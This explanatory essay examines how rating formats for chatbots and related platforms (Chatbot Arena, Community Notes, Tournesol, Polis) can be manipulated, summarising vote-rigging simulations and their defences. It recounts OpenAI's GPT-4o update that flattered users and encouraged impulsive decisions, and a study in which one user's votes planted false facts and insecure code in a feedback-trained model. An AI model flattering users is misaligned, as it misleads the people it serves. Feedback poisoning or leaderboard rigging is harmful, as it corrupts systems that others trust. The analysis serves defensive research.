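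A participant can take part in this manipulation without knowing anything about the other answers. She can give the lowest rating to whichever answer she sees, without ever reversing her order of preference. If a fifth of the liberals did the same, the balanced answer would win again, but an organised campaign on one side would not be offset in this way.

Stray and colleagues mention other ways to measure balance, such as choosing the answer whose lower score, liberal or conservative, is highest. Under-reporting would still work in this example, but the share of conservatives needed would rise from about 18 per cent to about 30 per cent. They would have to lower the conservative score of the balanced answer until it fell below the liberal score of the conservative answer.

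Participants could also lie about which side they are on. A liberal who claims to be conservative and then approves of the liberal answer makes that answer look more balanced than it is. The developer could ask for positions long before she asks for ratings, but she could not verify what people told her.

The gain from such lies depends on the issue. On average, each side's approval of the balanced answer was less than 10 per cent below its approval of an answer written for that side. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 per cent lower, so they would have had much more to gain from defeating the balanced answer. These calculations use the published averages to test the definition, and are not evidence that anyone in the study under-reported their approval.

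### Votes on principles and ratings of separate conversations

Anthropic has collected acceptability judgements on principles instead of answers. In 2023, it worked with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project to draft a public constitution, a list of principles for training a chatbot. About 1,000 Americans voted to agree or disagree with proposed statements, and could add their own. They used Polis, an online platform that groups participants by how they vote. The project, called Collective Constitutional AI, favoured statements that had support across the groups.

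Participants who can only agree or disagree cannot exaggerate how strongly they feel, and they vote on each statement separately, as under a quota rule. But a rule that requires support from every group gives members of small groups more influence. Polis measures this support by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement. Suppose 900 participants form one group and 100 form another, and 90 per cent of each agree with a statement. Its score is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If 20 members of the small group switch to disagreeing, the score falls to 0.63. If 20 members of the large group switch instead, it falls only to about 0.79.

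People who sincerely oppose a statement have no need to lie about it under this rule. But if only a limited number of statements can enter the constitution, a small group could vote against popular statements it accepts to make room for its own. Polis forms the groups from the votes, so a campaign might also create a separate group by telling its members to vote alike on many statements. Both possibilities are inferences from the method, and nothing indicates that they affected Anthropic's constitution.

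PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, contains ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Participants wrote their own prompts and rated the answers from different chatbots. Stray and colleagues point out that approval rates cannot be calculated from these ratings because participants judged different answers.

It also means that no other rater can offset an exaggerated rating of an answer, so taking the median would give no protection unless the reward model pooled that rating with ratings of similar answers to other people's prompts.

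### Ratings and rankings that disagree

If honest ratings and rankings always matched, a developer could collect both and treat a mismatch as a sign of manipulation. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, found that they often disagree. They collected ratings of single answers on a seven-point scale, and separately asked annotators which of two answers was better or whether they were equal. For 500 pairs judged by humans, the results compare as follows:

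| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats favour the same answer | 27.3% |
| Both formats make the answers equal | 13.3% |
| One format makes the answers equal and the other favours one | 45.0% |
| The formats favour opposite answers | 14.2% |

The researchers report that the two formats disagree about 60 per cent of the time, but three-quarters of those disagreements involve a tie in one format. Many ties are unsurprising, since annotators rated most answers above 4 and gave a large share the maximum of 7. Someone who thinks one excellent answer is slightly better than another may be unable to show it with ratings.

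In about a third of the pairs where both formats produced a preference, the preferences were opposite. These complete reversals are harder to explain. In one example, annotators who compared two answers preferred the denser one, while those who rated the answers separately marked it down for its density and for not following the instructions. People may therefore apply different standards to an answer seen alone than to two seen together.

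The study does not show that individual annotators contradicted themselves, because different people may have rated and compared the same pair of answers. Annotators often disagreed even when they used the same format. When four annotators compared the same answers, the fourth agreed with the majority of the other three only about 63 per cent of the time, counting it as half an agreement when only one of the two verdicts was a tie.

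The format also affected which chatbot looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from a small language model. When humans compared the selected answers with a reference model's, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the small model's win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When humans gave ratings instead, the gains were about 4 and 5 points respectively. A developer who can choose the evaluation format may therefore be able to favour one system even if every rater answers honestly.

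These results come from small models and early annotation by AI, but human raters still have this difficulty. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that even qualified human evaluators were often inconsistent when they compared complex, high-quality answers. For example, an evaluator may prefer A to B and B to C, but prefer C to A.

CoVal contains clearer evidence of participants contradicting themselves, because the same people both flagged and ranked the answers. On the beef prompt, one participant flagged answer D as unacceptable but ranked it second for what would be best for the world, above two answers they had not flagged. On a prompt about whether illegal immigrants take jobs from citizens, a participant flagged answer B as unacceptable for promoting a particular point of view, then ranked it first and praised its account of the facts.

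These contradictions are evidence of strategy only if the raters had a motive to misreport. The participant who flagged B, their own favourite, could only have hurt its chances. If Joan wanted B to lose to A, she could flag B, C and D and rank A first without contradicting herself. A consistency check would therefore catch the participant who flagged their favourite but miss Joan.

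## Deployed systems whose raters have something to gain

Unlike in those studies, some people on public platforms stand to gain if one answer beats another. A company gains customers if its chatbot tops a league table, and a campaign benefits if a correction to its claims never appears. Some of these companies and campaigns may use false accounts, which can swing a result under any format, so a platform can be easy to manipulate for reasons unrelated to its format.

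### Pairwise comparisons on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two randomly chosen models and picks the better answer. The site fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes, so its ranking resembles a Borda count. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a high rank has substantial promotional value. The site hides the models' names from voters to prevent favouritism, but researchers could usually recognise a model from its answers.

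Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, simulated dishonest voting on a copy of the site's records, with about 1.7 million votes on 129 models. They assumed that the manipulator recognises her target model 95 per cent of the time. Some of their results are:

| Change in a model's rank | Dishonest votes added | Comparisons viewed |
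|---|---|---|
| Fifth to fourth | 322 | 18,000 |
| First to second | 557 | 35,000 |
| Third to fourth | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| Fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The manipulator views far more comparisons than she votes on, because each model appears in fewer than 2 per cent of them. Models that already have many votes are usually harder to move. The third-placed model had more than 77,000 votes, and pushing it down one place took as many dishonest votes as lifting the fifth-placed model to the top.

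Min and colleagues found that a manipulator can also raise her model's rank by voting dishonestly in contests between other models. Bradley–Terry scores depend on one another, so if model Y loses to a weak model, other models' wins over Y count for less. In their main simulation, a manipulator who voted in 20,000 comparisons raised her model by about four places if she misreported only in its own contests, and by about ten if she misreported in all of them. She could gain five or six places even if her model never appeared. With separate ratings or approval marks, a false report about Y would not change her own model's total.

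A company could do this without false accounts. If 1,000 employees shared the 206,000 comparisons in the table, each would view 206. Huang and colleagues concede that it would be almost impossible to stop a rich manipulator who hired enough people to vote.

The two teams warned the site's operators in August and September 2024. In January 2025 the operators said they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. They already used bot detection, rate limits and checks for malicious users, and were adding logins and reCAPTCHA tests. Huang and colleagues estimate that manipulation would cost about $440 without such defences.

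These measures make extra votes more expensive, but identifying dishonest votes among those already cast is harder. Min and colleagues tested a filter that discards a vote if the losing model had more than a 70 per cent chance of winning, but the manipulator still gained six or seven places. If one model normally beats another three times in four, such a filter also discards every honest vote for the weaker model over the stronger one.

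### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down in ChatGPT

ChatGPT users can give an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, which is a kind of acceptability mark. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the update made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on these marks. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. It also believes that users' marks probably made the problem worse because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

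This distortion did not require any strategy, so a strategyproof rule would not have helped. Someone who describes an impulsive plan and receives enthusiastic praise may honestly like the answer. Her thumbs-up shows that she liked it, but it is poor evidence that a chatbot should behave that way. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

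The same bias weakened the tests that might have caught the problem. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used the product. The users seemed to like it, but some expert testers found its behaviour slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. Pairwise comparisons apparently gave no clearer warning than the thumbs ratings, so switching formats might not have prevented the mistake. OpenAI instead promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over behavioural problems even when measures of user satisfaction look good.

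Users can also give such feedback dishonestly. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that a single ordinary user could make lasting changes to a model trained on feedback, for everyone who used it. Using only prompts and votes on the answers, a user could introduce false facts, less secure code and invented financial news.

A limit on how many answers one user can mark would reduce this influence, although she could get around it with false accounts.

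### Agreement between opponents in Community Notes

On the social network X, contributors to Community Notes write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts. Other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X publishes a note only if contributors who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), several of whom work on the system at X, explain in *Gaming Consensus* how it scores notes. The algorithm predicts rater u's rating of note n as μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n, where μ is the overall average and i_u is the rater's leniency. f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a line that typically corresponds to political orientation, so f_u·f_n is the part of the rating that comes from their being on the same side. i_n is the note's helpfulness, which must exceed 0.40.

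Suppose 100 raters at position −0.5 all rate a note 1, and ten raters at 0.5 all rate it 0. The mean rating is 0.91. The algorithm in effect draws a straight line through the two groups' ratings and takes its height at position 0, which is 0.5. Subtracting a typical μ of 0.17 leaves 0.33, so X does not publish the note. This calculation ignores raters' leniency and a correction that pulls the estimates towards zero.

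A rater in the group of ten who changed her rating to 1 would raise the line's height at 0 by 0.05, while a rater in the group of 100 who changed hers to 0 would lower it by only 0.005. As with Polis, each member of the smaller group has more influence over the result.

The algorithm estimates a rater's position from her past ratings, so a manipulator can run accounts that appear to disagree and have them all support the same note. Selvam and colleagues used real notes less than two weeks old to calculate how many extra ratings this would take. Up to 10.7 per cent of notes scoring below the median needed fewer than ten extra ratings. This share drops to 7 per cent if the accounts can reach only the range of positions that the researchers achieved in simulation. No note that scored below −0.05, the threshold for an unhelpful note, could pass with so few ratings.

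X requires a phone number from a trusted carrier, so ten accounts cost about $30 a month. False accounts are the main danger here because an attacker has to make one person's opinion look like agreement between opponents.

Under the algorithm, a rater can also help a note she supports by voting against it. If everyone who has rated a note is at −0.5 and rates it 1, a single rating of 0 from someone at −1 can make the fitted line rise more steeply towards the centre, which increases the note's score. Under an approval count or a quota rule, rejecting an option can never help it.

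Real raters can do harm without disguising their positions. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. When about 20 per cent of raters consistently rejected helpful notes from one political side, the algorithm published none of those notes, while the other side's were unaffected. Between 5 and 19 per cent of raters could suppress nine-tenths of the notes they targeted, depending on how polarised the raters were and whose notes they chose to rate.

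The algorithm is meant to exclude such people by dropping raters who agree with its verdicts less than two-thirds of the time. But if there are enough dishonest raters, they change the verdicts and then appear reliable. In a simulation where they rejected helpful notes from both sides, the filter stopped working when they made up about 12 per cent of raters.

Even when all raters were honest, the algorithm withheld 30 to 40 per cent of helpful notes in the baseline simulation, and more than 80 per cent when raters differed greatly in leniency. In a separate test where 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, it withheld only 1.3 per cent. The notes in that test varied less in helpfulness, but missing ratings probably account for much of the difference. A developer with a small panel can avoid missing ratings by asking every member to rate every option.

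Because of Selvam and colleagues' work, X now scores each note a second time using only ratings that it requested from contributors, and holds the note back if the two scores differ too much. If X asked 1 per cent of accounts to rate each note, a manipulator would need 100 times as many accounts. The check would not stop the dishonest raters in Truong and colleagues' simulations. If they made up 20 per cent of all raters, they would also make up about 20 per cent of the sample. And because the check can only hold notes back, it would not restore the ones they had suppressed.

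### Limits on influence in Tournesol

Tournesol, a platform run by a Swiss association, asks people which YouTube videos they would recommend more widely. Users compare two videos on a scale from −10 to 10, so each comparison records which video they prefer and by how much. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes the software that has turned these comparisons into scores since September 2023.

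The software first calculates personal scores for each user and then rescales them by comparing users who judged the same videos. If Joan's scores for two videos are 2 points apart and other people's are usually 4 points apart, the software roughly doubles all her scores. Joan therefore gains little by exaggerating every judgement by the same factor, though she can still exaggerate about a single video, as she could under simpler kinds of rescaling.

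The method builds on *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022), which proves a guarantee called Lipschitz resilience. Removing one rater's reports can change any option's score by at most a fixed amount L, so F dishonest raters can change it by at most F × L. The mean lacks this guarantee because one rater can report an enormous number, and the median lacks it when an option has only one rater.

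Allouah and colleagues modify the median by choosing the score z that minimises z²/(2L) + Σ|z − θₙ|, where θₙ is rater n's score for the option. Minimising the sum alone would give the median, and the first term pulls the result towards zero. Unless z equals some rater's score, it is L times the number of raters who scored the option above z minus the number who scored it below, that is, z = L × (number above − number below).

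With L at 0.1, the value Tournesol uses, a single rater who gives a video a score of 5 raises its overall score only to 0.1. But three honest raters who all think it deserves 1 raise it only to 0.3, and it takes ten to reach 1.

This rule also limits what a rater can gain by exaggerating. The lone rater could report 50 instead of 5 and the score would still be 0.1. For a single option on a fixed scale, the rule amounts to one of Moulin's medians with fixed ballots, so it is strategyproof if raters have single-peaked preferences.

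That does not make the whole system strategyproof, because a rater's other judgements affect how the software rescales this one. Allouah and colleagues leave the question open. Tournesol's version also gives an uncertain score less pull when it is close to the collective result, so a rater can sometimes increase her pull, up to the limit, by exaggerating her opinion.

Allouah and colleagues also calculate how many honest raters are enough to guarantee that the method recovers an opinion they all share. Each option needs more than (8/L) × (G/g)² raters, where G is the largest gap between any two options' true scores and g is the smallest nonzero gap. Four videos with true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2 would each need more than 1,280 raters when L is 0.1, and halving L would double that number.

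Tournesol had far less data than this. Its users had made about 190,000 comparisons of 35,000 videos, so each video had appeared in about 11 on average. However, the formula gives a sufficient number of raters, and fewer may be enough. In Allouah and colleagues' simulations with 150 voters, setting L at 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly when everyone was honest.

The guarantee limits each account's influence, so Tournesol also has to limit false accounts. It trusts people with email addresses from organisations that control who gets one, such as the World Health Organization. Trusted users can vouch for others, but if a fully trusted user vouches for one person, that person gets only about 0.13 of a full vote. Accounts that nobody has vouched for share a limited amount of voting weight on each video. If 20 fully trusted users have publicly compared a video, the accounts nobody has vouched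 for get four full votes between them.

A hundred such accounts would get 0.04 of a vote each, whether they belonged to one manipulator or to 100 honest newcomers. Hoang and colleagues describe this as a way to give untrusted users some say without sacrificing security, but it can leave honest people with ordinary email addresses very little influence.

Tournesol also favours videos that most people consider good over those that divide opinion. It aims for the score that about 80 per cent of raters would meet or exceed, rather than the median. One low score then balances about four high ones, so a small hostile group has more influence than it would under the median.

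### What one report can change

A real rater who replaces her honest report with a false one can have more effect than a manipulator who adds a false report. On Chatbot Arena, switching a vote between two evenly matched models takes a win from one and gives it to the other, which has about twice the effect of adding a vote. Under Allouah and colleagues' modified median, an extra rater can move the result by at most L, while an existing rater who changes her score from below the result to above it can move the result by up to 2L.

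Raw numbers suggest that Community Notes is much easier to manipulate than Chatbot Arena, because nine ratings can be enough to publish a note while a model may need thousands of votes to rise a few places. Most of this difference disappears when we account for the number of existing reports:

| Change | Reports added | Existing reports | Added as a share of existing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena model from fifth to first | 3,127 | 47,703 | 7% |
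| Arena model from 129th to 125th | 381 | 2,443 | 16% |
| Publishing a vulnerable note | 9 | 69 (average for all notes) | 13% |

Even these percentages do not show which ballot is safer. The last row covers only the notes that are easiest to push over the threshold, and assumes they have an average number of ratings. The simulations of Chatbot Arena and Community Notes also left out some of the defences the platforms use, whereas Tournesol's limit comes from a proof.

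The platforms also check identity in different ways. X asks for a phone number and Tournesol considers email addresses, while Chatbot Arena was just starting to add logins when Huang and colleagues published their results. If one platform had less manipulation than another, its identity checks could be the reason.

A fairer test would use one platform and verified raters. Chatbot Arena could randomly assign each logged-in visitor to pick the better answer, mark each answer as acceptable or not, or rate both answers. If some visitors worked for AI companies, researchers could measure how much more often those visitors favoured their employer's model than other visitors did, and whether the difference depended on the format.
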